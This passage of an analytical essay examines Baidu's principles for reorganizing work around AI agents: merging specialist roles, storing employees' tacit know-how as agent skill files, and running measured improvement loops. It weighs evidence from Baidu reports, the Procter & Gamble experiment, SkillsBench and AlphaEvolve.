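Much of the burden of coordination is time spent in queues. At the retailer, the request for the delivery page might pass through five roles: an analyst, a designer, a programmer, a tester and someone who releases the finished page. The programmer needs two days and the others half a day each, for a total of four days of work. But all five are busy with other requests, so the page waits one day for the analyst, two days each for the designer, the programmer and the tester, and one day for release. It is ready after 12 days, eight of them spent waiting.

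Suppose AI halves the time every task takes, and a generalist takes 50% longer than the specialists do. The generalist also waits only once, for a day, before starting.

| Arrangement | Days of work | Days of waiting | Days until ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Five specialists with AI | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| One generalist | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| One generalist with AI | 3 | 1 | 4 |
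| Five specialists with AI and half the waiting | 2 | 4 | 6 |

AI alone gets the page to customers only two days sooner, a small saving, as with the complaint that spent nine of its ten days waiting for approval. Most of the speedup comes from removing the queues, and one generalist without AI is faster than five specialists with it.

The generalist with AI finishes first but uses three days of labor, while the specialists with AI use two. If the retailer has many requests and pays its staff by the day, it may prefer to keep the specialists and shorten the queues, for example by having them take on fewer things at once. A generalist makes most sense when delay is expensive or when the workload for each specialty varies a lot from week to week, leaving some specialists overloaded and others with little to do.

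The example also suggests that the principle should help least when work is predictable, as in processing standard invoices. A company can then coordinate specialists with rules and schedules set in advance, and the specialists rarely need to talk. Handovers do the most damage when each request is new and people have to keep asking one another what they meant.

### What Baidu's teams reported

Baidu's digital-human unit, which develops computer-generated people, went furthest toward generalists. It merged its product, development, design and testing posts into one role called Builder, and each Builder works with an AI tool the unit made. According to 钛媒体, a request used to pass through five people and take at least ten days, but a new graduate delivered a complete one in a day with AI's help. ifanr reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the unit completed 564 product iterations, increased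 output per person by 125.3% and cut delivery time by 28.8%.

These averages are good, but the gains are too small for a unit in which everyone works like the new graduate. Going from ten days to one is a 90% cut. If ten days was typical, the average would fall by 28.8% if about a third of all requests sped up that much and the rest didn't change. 零态LT counts only "six or more" requests that one person delivered from start to finish. Six is a minimum, and a request may not be the same as an iteration, but it is a very small number compared with 564 iterations. Most of the unit's improvement probably came from work that still passed between people.

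The two percentages also imply that people had more work open at once. By Little's law, the number of requests in progress equals the rate at which a team finishes them multiplied by the time each one takes. If both percentages refer to the same kind of request, output per person rose to 2.25 times its old level while delivery time fell to 0.71 times, so each person had about 1.6 times as many requests in progress. That fits a team whose members start an agent on one request and work on another while it runs, but it would also fit a team that had begun to split its work into smaller iterations.

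At about the same time, Baidu also made the unit an independent department as part of a wider reshuffle, according to 魏 (2026), *百度成立数字人创新业务部*, published in Beijing Business Today on 7 June. New leadership, staff or priorities may have contributed to the next quarter's results.

Baidu's visual-AI team, Yijian (一见), has about a hundred people and builds systems that check camera footage for businesses such as factories, railways and shops. In its first pilot, three people working with AI agents produced a first version in two weeks and had tested a working system within a month. 紫牛新闻 reports that overall efficiency then rose by 60 to 70%, that the department's capability doubled, and that response time for customers' requests fell from about a month to days. The efficiency and capability figures must measure different things, since a 60 to 70% rise is not a doubling. 冯 (2026), in *近万家门店上线视觉AI巡检系统*,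 a DoNews column, says the team had already spent almost ten years on visual AI, starting with difficult industrial sites such as steel and chemical plants. Three people could probably not have gone as fast without that experience.

The most dramatic figures come from a team that prepares data for self-driving cars. 紫牛新闻 reports that two people did in one month what a traditional team of ten would have done in about three. That is a 15-fold reduction in labor, from about 30 person-months to two, yet the article puts the improvement in development efficiency at about eightfold. Both figures could be right if the ten people would have spent only about half their time on the project, which would make the comparison roughly 16 person-months to two, or if the eightfold figure covers only part of the work. The article doesn't explain the difference, and its figure for the traditional team appears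 to be an estimate of how long the job would normally take. The article also reports that an AI worker found problems in under five minutes, down from more than two hours, which matches the 24-fold improvement it gives.

In Baidu's cloud business, the combined role is called forward-deployed engineer. Previously, sales and solutions staff knew the customer's industry, a delivery team installed the system at the customer's site, and product developers collected feedback at headquarters. A forward-deployed engineer covers all three. This should help most with knowledge that gets lost when one team passes it to another, such as why a factory's night shift ignores a certain alarm. By Baidu's count, these engineers have put systems into use in more than 100 business situations, in industries from finance to carmaking. Without the number of engineers or the cost, the count is little evidence of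 productivity.

According to 钛媒体, no executive planned the role. Staff working with customers found that AI let them do all three kinds of work, and management then named the role and spread it. That origin is in tension with Li's warning to Yang Yuanqing about relying too much on change from below. The role also exists at Microsoft, which has put $2.5 billion into a team of about 6,000 forward-deployed engineers, according to the same column. Both companies have replaced narrow jobs with a broader one, which is a less radical change than replacing jobs with tasks. Other Chinese companies may be doing the same. On the day of Li's speech, DoNews' headlines alongside *李彦宏：百度内部每天的活跃智能体数一年内增至 3.7 万* (2026) included a leaked claim that the travel company Ctrip was merging its product, programming and operations roles.

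The DuMate team shows that a company can also shorten handovers while keeping its specialists. In the process DoNews describes, a product manager tells the agent what users need and which direction to take. The agent analyzes the request, builds a realistic prototype and proposes how to implement it. A designer then adjusts how it looks and works, a developer builds it from the finished prototype, and the team checks the result against its standards. A typical request now takes two days to go from analysis to a plan ready to hand over, down from seven. The developer no longer has to guess what the product manager meant, which takes up a lot of time in many software teams. This process is close to the retailer's fifth arrangement and requires no change to job titles.

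All these figures come from Baidu or from writers who admire it, and they describe teams whose results Baidu chose to present. They include no similar team that used the same AI tools but kept its work organized by job. The gains may well be real, but the figures don't show how much of them came from reorganizing.

### The Procter & Gamble experiment

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that separates the effect of AI from the effect of having a colleague. The experiment ran between May and July 2024 as a one-day online workshop. Employees developed proposals for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care or grooming, and the best proposals went to the heads of those units.

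The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know which group a proposal came from scored its quality from 1 to 10, and most proposals got at least three scores. The version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* in *Organization Science* analyzes data from 791 of the 826 participants. The table gives average differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores varied among people working alone without AI.

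| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 |
| Two people without AI | 115 | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations lifts an average proposal above about 64% of those that people wrote alone without AI. One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. Adding a colleague to someone who already had AI raised quality by only 0.02 standard deviations. For this task, AI seemed to replace much of what a second person contributed.

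The gain for existing teams is less certain. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than pairs without it, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). A company that already does this work in pairs therefore has stronger evidence that AI would let fewer people produce proposals of the same quality than that it would improve the pairs' proposals.

The best support for Li comes from the proposals people wrote. Without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-focused ones, but both groups wrote more balanced proposals when they used AI. The tool gave them some access to the other department's knowledge, which people need to work across job boundaries.

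*The Cybernetic Teammate* also finds that AI mainly improved the quality of the ideas people generated, while human judgment remained useful for choosing among them. So even in a favorable case, a generalist with an agent is better at proposing ideas than at judging them, and a specialist may still be useful for the judging.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about delivering finished work. Participants at the workshop wrote proposals, so nobody had to fix bugs, maintain a product or explain a failure to a customer. The pairs were random and worked together online for one day, so established teams might coordinate better. People in the AI groups also received an hour of training and a set of recommended prompts, which may account for some of their advantage. Each pair covered two fields, while a Baidu Builder covers four.

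### Depth, responsibility and independent checks

Specialists who become generalists risk losing the depth that made them valuable. Becker and Murphy assume that people start out with the same abilities and become good at different things by spending time learning them. In their example with θ at 0.5, each worker spends a third of the time learning. Someone who does five kinds of task has to divide that learning among them, and is less than half as productive per hour at each task as someone who does only that one. An agent can make up for the missing practice in today's work, but if everyone spends the next ten years doing a little of everything, it is unclear who will notice the agent's subtle mistakes. *The Cybernetic Teammate* cites research in which earlier technologies reduced people's opportunities to learn. Storing specialists' know-how for others to use might slow the loss, if it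 captures enough of what they know.

Organizing work by task can make responsibility clearer or harder to trace, depending on the kind of company that results. A single Builder who handles a whole request can't blame a mistake on someone else, as people in five separate roles can, which is a good argument for the role. But in a network of temporary teams, people may have moved on by the time a fault appears. If the retailer's delivery page starts to double-book vans six months later, the person who set the deadline may be working on warehouse software, and the agent that wrote the code can't be held responsible. Luo Yu, who heads organization and talent development at Baidu, told the company's forum that jobs and responsibilities have to change together, according to 紫牛新闻. Fixed jobs make it easy to find out who is responsible, so a company that abolishes them needs a record of who owns each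 result after the team disperses.

Having one person do every step also removes an independent check. Suppose the builder at the retailer misunderstands what the customer wanted in ten of 100 requests. A separate tester who reads the original requests might catch eight of those mistakes, while a builder who tests the work against the same misunderstanding might catch three. An agent that writes tests from the builder's instructions doesn't solve this, because the mistake then goes into both the code and the tests. Baidu's Builder role includes testing. A team that ships twice as much with three times as many faults may not have gained anything, but the results that 钛媒体 and 零态LT report for the digital-human unit don't include the number of faults.

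A second person, or a separate agent that sees the customer's request but not the builder's instructions, can restore much of the check, but this brings back a handover. If the delivery page waits two days for a tester, the generalist with AI needs about six days instead of four, which is still half the original 12. The retailer could skip the extra check when someone rewords a page and require it for anything that moves a van or refunds money.

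## Can employees' unwritten know-how be stored for others and for AI agents?

A builder who takes over work from several specialists also needs much of what they know. Li's second principle, storing tacit knowledge, is meant to meet that need. Li claims that a company can store its employees' know-how and that rivals cannot copy, poach or buy the result. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

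### Knowing more than you can say

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, pointed out that people can ride a bicycle without knowing how they keep their balance, or while having the wrong idea of how they do it. Nobody learns to ride by working out the rule for balancing, which Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, quotes from another of Polanyi's works. The rule is that cyclists stay up by steering through a series of curves, and for a given lean, the sharpness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so doubling the speed makes the curve a quarter as sharp.

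Polanyi's explanation is that experts rely on details they aren't paying attention to. Someone hammering a nail watches the nail and relies on the feel of the hammer without thinking about it. A pianist who starts to think about each finger plays badly. Experts rely on many such details at once, so to describe their work to a colleague, they have to pay attention to things they normally don't notice. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they need practice with patients to recognize the disease.

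Polanyi thought skills could be partly analyzed. Studies of movement can identify some of what a skilled person does, and this can help in training. But a learner who has mastered all the pieces still has to find the knack of putting them together.

Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi brought the idea into management with their 1995 book *The Knowledge-Creating Company*. They were much more optimistic about putting such knowledge into words. They argued that companies create knowledge by converting it between tacit and explicit forms in a repeatable cycle. The third column applies their four conversions to the furniture retailer.

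| Conversion | From and to | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Socialization | Tacit to tacit | A new clerk sits beside the best complaints clerk and copies what they do |
| Externalization | Tacit to explicit | The clerk puts the method into words |
| Combination | Explicit to explicit | A manager merges the clerk's method with records of late carriers |
| Internalization | Explicit to tacit | Other clerks follow the guide until they no longer need to look at it |

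Li's principle is mostly about externalization. Nonaka and Takeuchi illustrated it with a bread machine that the Japanese company Matsushita launched in 1987. An early prototype made poor bread, so the software developer Ikuko Tanaka trained with the head baker at a hotel in Osaka. The baker could not explain how to knead, so Tanaka learned by watching, copying and failing. Tanaka described the movement to the engineers as a "twisting stretch" and told them when to make the machine's propeller stronger or faster. The engineers also went to the hotel and kneaded dough themselves. After a year of trial and error, they added ribs inside the case to hold the dough back while the propeller stretched it, and the machine's bread became as good as the bread Tanaka had learned to make.

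Tsoukas thinks this account misreads Polanyi by treating tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has written down yet. He argues that every explicit statement depends on tacit knowledge, just as a map is useful only to someone who can match it to the streets. In his view, people can show tacit knowledge in what they do but cannot convert it. *Gourlay on Tacit Knowledge* (Klein, 2006) reprints the abstract of another critique, which accepted that three of the four conversions were plausible but found simpler explanations for all the evidence it examined.

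Tsoukas is right that nobody could learn to bake from the words "twisting stretch", but Matsushita was able to build a machine that made good bread without knowing everything the baker knew. A company that stores know-how for agents is in a similar position, because a skill can be useful without making anyone an expert. The bread machine's history also suggests that an interview and a form may not be enough to collect that know-how, since Tanaka had to spend time as an apprentice and the engineers had to keep testing their work.

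Much unwritten know-how is easier to store than the skill of kneading. If the retailer's clerk knows that one carrier usually runs late before public holidays, they can say so when someone asks. Li's principle covers both this kind of knowledge and the kind Polanyi described, but a company can expect to store the clerk's kind much more successfully.

### From an expert to a skill file

To store the best clerk's way of handling late deliveries, the retailer could take five steps:

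1. Record how the clerk works. A colleague collects a few dozen recent cases, watches the clerk handle new ones, and asks about each decision while the clerk still remembers it.
2. Write short instructions with examples, including cases where the method does not apply.
3. Test the instructions on real complaints that the writer did not use. An agent answers each one twice, with and without the skill, and the clerk compares the replies without knowing which is which.
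4. Publish the skill on the company's platform, with the name of the person who looks after it.
5. Revise it when replies fail or when the business changes.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, describe the usual format. A skill is a folder with one required file of plain-language instructions, called SKILL.md. The folder may also hold scripts, templates, reference documents and worked examples. The agent first scans a short description of each skill, and opens the rest only if the skill looks relevant. The retailer's file might look like this:

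```
name: late-delivery-complaints
description: Use when a customer complains that a delivery
  is late or that the date has changed.

1. Look up the order and count the dates already missed.
2. If this is the first, apologize and give the new date.
3. If there was an earlier one, get a date the carrier will
   guarantee before you reply. Do not open with a discount.
4. If the carrier will not guarantee a date, offer a refund
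   or a similar item from stock.

Do not use for damaged goods.
Ask a person before refunding more than 2,000 yuan.

Files: sample-replies.md, carrier-delays.csv
```

Most of the clerk's know-how is in step 3. The rest covers where the agent should look and when it should stop. Real skills are not much longer. In a sample of more than 767,000 public skills, the median instruction file was about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two pages.

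Testing brings out knowledge that the clerk would not think to mention. For example, the agent might promise a guaranteed date to a customer who is moving house a few days earlier. The clerk would reject that reply at once, although they had never thought of "check whether the customer is moving" as a rule. Tanaka's instructions to the engineers worked in much the same way, because correcting a bad attempt is often easier than describing a good one. Although Tsoukas has doubts about conversion, he recommends this kind of conversation, in which people help one another notice things about their own work.

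Revising is the easiest step to neglect. The *Skill Improvement Mandate* from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source software, requires contributors to update the relevant skill in the same batch of changes as the work. They must also correct any skill that turns out to be wrong, because an agent that finds two conflicting documents may follow the wrong one.

### Do skills improve agents' work?

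Li and colleagues tested agents on 87 tasks, such as analyzing company filings, detecting network intrusions and processing scientific data. Most would take a human specialist at least an hour. Each agent attempted every task three times with skills and three times without, and a program checked the results. The skills came from people with experience in the field, and the researchers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task.

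On average across 18 combinations of model and harness, agents passed 33.9% of the tasks without skills and 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Skills helped most in natural science, where the pass rate rose from 42.0% to 70.8%. In office work, which is closer to what Li has in mind, it rose from 40.5% to 53.0%.

For three of the combinations, the researchers also asked the agents to write their own skills before starting, and the agents then did worse than with no skills.

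| Model and harness | Pass rate without skills | Change with human-curated skills | Change with skills the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some put effort into writing skills that should have gone into the task, and some followed confidently worded instructions that were wrong. A model that writes instructions from information it already has adds no expertise, so this result is good evidence for Li's view that employees have useful knowledge that models lack.

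Models can write good skills if they can also improve them. *Skill∞* (2026) tested a method that starts with a generic skill and optimizes it automatically. On the same benchmark, agents passed 60.7% of tasks with these skills, compared with 56.4% for human-curated skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills the agent wrote for itself without optimizing them. The lead over human-curated skills is small, and the benchmark has a program that checks whether answers are right, which much office work lacks. Still, a company may not need its experts to write every skill, as long as someone can judge the results.

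In *SkillsBench*, short and medium-length skills raised pass rates by about 20 points, while comprehensive documentation raised them by 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 or 19 for tasks with fewer. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills reduced the pass rate, typically because they prescribed a cumbersome procedure where the agent's usual approach worked better. A company that uploads all its manuals should therefore expect little improvement in its agents' performance.

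The average gain in ordinary work would probably be smaller than 16.6 points. The researchers dropped tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. If half of a company's tasks were like that, its average gain would be about half as large. The agents were also given skills that people had chosen for the task, while an employee's agent has to choose from whatever the company has installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) makes this criticism of the existing evidence. It sets out a test that compares using no skill, a hand-picked skill and a skill chosen automatically from a library, with and without memory of earlier work.

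Choosing among skills gets harder as the library grows, and Baidu already has more than 20,000 of them. 钛媒体 reports that the company's digital-human unit added 130 skills and 729 other pieces of knowledge in the third quarter of 2026. That is about nine additions a day. Testing each one on real cases would take a lot of work, but without tests a team cannot tell which ones make its agents worse.

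### Learning from records of good work

The best evidence that stored know-how helps people comes from *Generative AI at Work*, a 2025 study by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that sells business software. An AI tool trained on past conversations, with extra weight on how the best workers handled them, suggested replies during live chats. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the economists could compare workers who had it with those who didn't yet.

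Workers with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for the less skilled and less experienced, and their messages came to resemble those of the best workers. Employees with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

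The model learned patterns from a large number of conversations, including some that the best workers might never have noticed, so nobody had to ask those workers to explain what they did. This gets around part of Polanyi's problem, but it requires many recorded examples of similar work and a way to tell which went well, as a support center has. A manager who chooses a new supplier every three years lacks both, so the company still has to rely on conversation and written instructions for that decision.

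Workers also seem to have learned from the AI tool's suggestions, at least over the months the study covered. When the tool went down, those who had used it still did better than they had before it arrived. This is some evidence against the worry that people who rely on AI stop learning.

### Baidu's assistant, workflow and power-grid tool

Baidu's main example of stored knowledge is dodo, an internal assistant built by a team of about ten people. According to 钛媒体, it reached 99% of regular employees within seven months, while 紫牛新闻 says it covers more than 90% of employees. Both could be right if the second figure includes interns or contractors, or is older. Dodo has handled more than ten million conversations, and the team has had more than 300 internal platforms adapted so that AI can work with them.

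Those numbers are impressive for such a small team. People seem to use the assistant often, since ten million conversations in a company of 30,000 would be more than 300 each. But the numbers only measure use, and an employee who asks dodo to shorten an email adds to the count without using anything a colleague knew. A better measure would be how often an answer draws on another team's know-how and whether it solves the problem.

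The DuMate team's workflow for product requests, which cut the time needed from seven days to two, is a closer match to Li's principle. The team stored the whole process as a skill, and DoNews reports that other product teams can reuse it by entering their own product information, code and source of requests. But the figures in DoNews come from the team that invented the process, whose members know the reasons behind each step. They don't show whether a team that had no part in designing it would save a similar amount of time.

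The best of Baidu's cases comes from another company, China Southern Power Grid, which supplies electricity to more than 200 million people in five provinces. Its local networks can often locate a fault and restore power automatically, but someone still has to find out what caused it. Guangxi alone had 8,215 permanent faults in 2025. An expert needed more than an hour to analyze each one by hand, so analyzing all of that year's faults would take more than 8,000 hours.

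Baidu and the grid's dispatch center built an assistant called 天璇伙伴 on DuMate. It draws on more than ten thousand records of past faults and on rules from experienced engineers. It connects fault records, switch signals and the layout of the lines into a chain of evidence. DoNews reports an accuracy of over 70% and a 12-fold gain in efficiency. The grid has introduced the tool in all 14 Guangxi cities and 112 counties.

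A 12-fold gain would cut an hour's analysis to five minutes, but at 70% accuracy, three answers in ten are wrong. If engineers spot every mistake immediately and redo those cases by hand, the average rises to 5 + 0.3 × 60, or 23 minutes, which is 2.6 times faster than manual analysis. If they also need ten minutes to check each answer, the average is 33 minutes and the gain is less than twofold. That would still be worth having, particularly in counties with no expert nearby. DoNews calls manual analysis error-prone but gives no accuracy rate for it, so the tool may be more or less accurate than the engineers whose experience it stores.

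Like the support center, the grid offers good conditions for storing expertise. Faults are frequent, sensors record them, and engineers can eventually find out what happened. A company following Li's advice could look for these conditions first.

### Can rivals copy a company's skills?

零态LT reports that Li calls stored know-how a company's deepest moat. The usual argument in management theory is the opposite. Know-how that exists only in people's practice is hard to copy because nobody can write it down, so a company that manages to write it down loses that protection.

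In *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, Kogut and Zander (1992) argued that companies exist partly because they share and transfer knowledge better than markets do. To grow, a company has to repeat what it does well in new places, but the steps that help it repeat its technology also make that technology easier for others to imitate, which Kogut and Zander called a paradox. In *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, a later study of how manufacturing know-how spreads, Zander and Kogut (1995) found that know-how moved faster when people could easily write it down and teach it. They warned that this ease might also benefit rivals.

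Skills make this problem worse than factory manuals did because they are small text files that work with different models. The median public skill, including attachments, is 7.2 kilobytes. At that size, 20,000 skills would take up about 144 megabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. An employee who moves to a competitor could now take their colleagues' know-how as well as what they remember.

Rivals can also get a lot of general know-how without stealing it. By spring 2026, Li and colleagues had counted just over two million public skills, most of them on marketplaces. A company gains no lasting advantage from a skill for preparing a standard tax return if its competitors can download a similar one. Baidu helps customers turn their know-how into tools, and a supplier that works with several companies in one industry may bring good methods from one company to another.

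Li's best defense is that the whole system is harder to copy than its files. The retailer's skill for late deliveries would be much less useful to a competitor without the same carriers, order records and refund agreements. Zander and Kogut describe firms as social communities whose members share ways of organizing and communicating, which a file does not contain. Hiring away employees has limits for the same reason. If know-how belonged only to individuals, a company could change its abilities simply by changing its staff, and Kogut and Zander argue that this does not happen.

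*SkillsBench* gives a rough idea of how much of a skill's benefit remains when it is used in a different harness. Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from skills in Claude Code, but only 11.1 from the same skills in OpenHands. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gain fell from 24.8 points to 19.0. The harness clearly matters, but both models kept 60 to 80% of the gain. The benchmark's tasks are self-contained, so a skill that depends on private records should lose more.

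Kogut and Zander's own answer to imitation was that a company stays ahead by innovating. It recombines what it knows into new abilities, so rivals copy something it has already improved. On this view, the retailer's advantage comes from how quickly it learns from its complaints, and a competitor with last year's skills would still be behind. This version of Li's claim is easier to defend, but it relies on his third principle, because a large store of skills that nobody improves would be easy to copy and soon out of date.

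Storing know-how can still be worthwhile even if competitors might copy it. The retailer may gain far more from 20 clerks who handle complaints well than it loses if a competitor learns the same method. It could also share ordinary skills with everyone and limit access to the few skills that give it an edge, such as how it sets prices. But that would restrict the sharing that Li wants.

### Why employees may keep know-how to themselves

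An expert who writes a good skill becomes easier to replace. Say the retailer's best clerk earns 20,000 yuan a year more than the others, and a skill based on that clerk's work would be worth 100,000 yuan a year to the retailer. The retailer could keep paying the extra 20,000 and still be 80,000 ahead, so both sides could gain. But once the skill is written, the retailer no longer depends on the clerk and may stop paying the extra. A clerk who expects this will leave out the best parts unless the retailer pays in advance or makes a promise it cannot easily break.

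In the customer-support study, the best workers supplied the most valuable examples but benefited least from the tool. They had no real chance to withhold their know-how, because the company already had their conversations.

In China, this conflict became public in the spring of 2026. According to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026), Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, released a free tool called colleague.skill in late March. It imports data from workplace apps such as Feishu and DingTalk so an agent can write weekly reports, carry out workflows and review code. Zhou wanted to preserve the team's memory, but users began talking about "refining" their colleagues into software. Jiang's *Colleague Skill*, a report for the South China Morning Post, describes how the project became a meme among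 young workers worried about their jobs.

Within a week, someone had published an answer called anti-distillation.skill. Caixin (2026) reported in June that it replaces the important insights in an employee's documents with "correct but useless nonsense", while the employee keeps the real version. Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps people decide which standard procedures to hand over and which kinds of judgment to keep. Anti-distillation.skill attracted more than four million views. That figure doesn't show how many people sabotaged their files, but even a few such documents would be a problem for a company whose agents rely on them.

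A manager would struggle to spot these documents by reading them, because they are accurate and may look thorough. Testing them on real cases would work better, since a skill without the insight should perform about as well as no skill. But someone who can recognize a good answer has to judge the results, and that person is often the expert who wrote the skill.

Some companies have already asked employees for this kind of help, or have gone ahead without them. Caixin describes Xu Kejia, a Stanford student who joined a large Chinese technology company as an intern to write animation scripts. Xu's real job was to teach an AI to write with a human feel, which often took longer than writing the script. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026), a China Daily report, describes a gaming media company in Shandong province where colleagues of an employee who had resigned found themselves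 talking to an AI model trained on that person's conversations and working habits. These are individual cases, and the practice can be uncontroversial. A software engineer at a cloud company in Seattle told Caixin that the team routinely put its experience into skills for reviewing code.

The law leaves much of this open. Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, argue that employees sell their labor but not the judgment they have developed through practice. Often no one can say how much of that judgment came from the company's training and how much from the person. Data protection law covers personal data and copyright covers written works, but neither clearly covers a way of making decisions. Song Xiaoran, a partner at a Beijing law firm, told Caixin that using employees' data to train AI goes beyond normal personnel management and requires their explicit consent.

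Companies could give employees a better reason to share. Some experts in Caixin's report propose "data dividends", which would give workers part of the value that others get from their skills. If the retailer pays for each skill, employees will submit many useless ones. If it pays whenever a colleague uses one, employees will write about common tasks and ignore the rare, expensive problems where experts are most valuable. Paying for how much a skill improves results on real cases is fairer, but the improvement is harder to measure.

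Secret recording captures what people did but not why, and it makes them less willing to correct the result, even though it may look cheaper. The retailer will need those corrections because carriers change their routes and customers change what they expect. One day, an angry customer may no longer want a guaranteed date. If the clerk has left by then, somebody else will have to notice and work out a new method.

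## Does measuring results and repeating the work produce steady improvement?

Li's third principle, designing closed loops, is meant to help a company notice when an old method stops working and find a better one. He summarized it as "measurable + looping = continuous evolution", and 零态LT adds that each round should build on what worked in the last. According to 新华网, Li said a company would become a highly automated organization made up of countless loops.

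A team that adopts a change only when the score improves can't get worse on that score, provided the score is accurate. But the team may find nothing better in the next round, and a better score may not leave the company better off.

### One round of a loop

Suppose the furniture retailer wants shorter van routes, measured by the distance its vans drive to deliver a day's orders. An agent proposes a change to the route-planning program, runs the new version on the orders from 30 past days, and calculates the distance. If the distance falls, the new version replaces the old one. Either way, the agent records what it tried and what happened.

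| Round | Change proposed | Kilometers a day | Decision | Lesson stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (current program) | 1,000 | | |
| 1 | Group orders by district | 960 | Keep | Vans cross the river less often |
| 2 | Send the fullest van out first | 975 | Reject | Departure order doesn't shorten routes |
| 3 | Let two vans share the outer suburbs | 940 | Keep | One van was driving out half empty |

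After three rounds, the routes are 6% shorter in a computer replay of 30 days of orders. Each replay takes seconds and needs no driving, so the agent can try thousands of versions overnight, and a bad one does no harm. Li's formula also covers improving the replies to complaints, but that is much harder, because every trial needs real customers, the results take weeks, and a bad reply may lose a sale.

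### AlphaEvolve and Famou

The most impressive loops so far have worked on problems that a computer can score. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced an agent that improves computer programs through a process resembling natural selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model alters some of the better programs found so far. An evaluator, which the user typically supplies, then scores the new versions, and the process repeats.

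AlphaEvolve was tested on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. In Google's data centers, a rule it found for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. It also made one operation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This cut total training time by only 1%, so the operation must have taken up about a twentieth of that time. Measuring results and repeating the work improves the step being measured, and the company's gain depends on how much that step matters.

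A follow-up post, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), added results from customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. FM Logistic, a transport company, improved its routing by 10.4% over a heavily optimized solution and saved more than 15,000 kilometers a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the original routes totaled only about 145,000 kilometers a year. Google sells the tool and chose which successes to publish, but those successes cover a wide range of work.

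Famou, Baidu's industrial agent, probably uses much the same method. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Baidu's cloud division that appears to be Famou under another name. Several agents first write a varied set of candidate programs, with optional guidance from experts. The system then divides the programs into groups, called "islands", that evolve separately and occasionally swap programs, so that one early success does not take over the whole search.

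On ALE-Bench, a set of optimization problems from programming contests, FM Agent scored 1,976, compared with 1,879 for a specialized agent using the same language model. It also beat AlphaEvolve at fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 2.634 to 2.63586, and FM Agent reached 2.63597.

Companies can now rent this kind of search. In July 2026, Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers, who supply an existing algorithm and their goals (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). A company therefore gains little lasting advantage from the search itself. Any advantage has to come from better data or from knowing better what to ask for.

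### Progress in jumps

Improvement is not very steady, even under good conditions. In a worked example from *The FM Agent*, the system searched for better ways to predict which credit-card customers would default. Its score rose from 0.7951 to 0.7964 in seven rounds, reached only 0.7969 by round 35, and then rose to 0.7981 by round 53. The 28 rounds in the middle produced less than a fifth of the total gain, and a manager watching them might reasonably have stopped the search.

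This pattern is common. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 121 runs, each lasting 100 rounds, of four similar systems. It calls the usual course "jackpot-then-flat". The best program at the end was typically only four to six successful changes from the starting point, and most other attempts contributed nothing to it.

The systems also repeated themselves. About 30% of the lines of code they added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier, and this share grew during nearly every run. Storing lessons should reduce this repetition, but only if agents use them. On mathematical problems, methods that used less computation often did as well as running more rounds. When the researchers took a program from partway through a run and adjusted its numerical settings with a standard technique, it matched or beat the run's final result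 in 13 of 15 cases.

"Continuous evolution" is therefore an optimistic description. A company should expect a few large gains, then long stretches of little improvement. It still pays for tokens during those stretches, so it needs a rule for when to stop.

### Cranes, laser cutters and audits

Of Baidu's examples, crane scheduling and container loading at the port of Qingdao seem best suited to measuring results and repeating the work. Planners can score a crane schedule by how long a ship has to stay in port, and can simulate the schedule before using it. Loading plans have more constraints. Heavy containers generally belong low in the ship, and containers for the next port shouldn't be underneath containers for later ports. Li said the agents had improved on the port's older algorithms, but China Youth Daily gives no figures. Even a gain of 1 or 2% could be valuable at a large port, but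 it would be easy to confuse with the effect of a quiet month.

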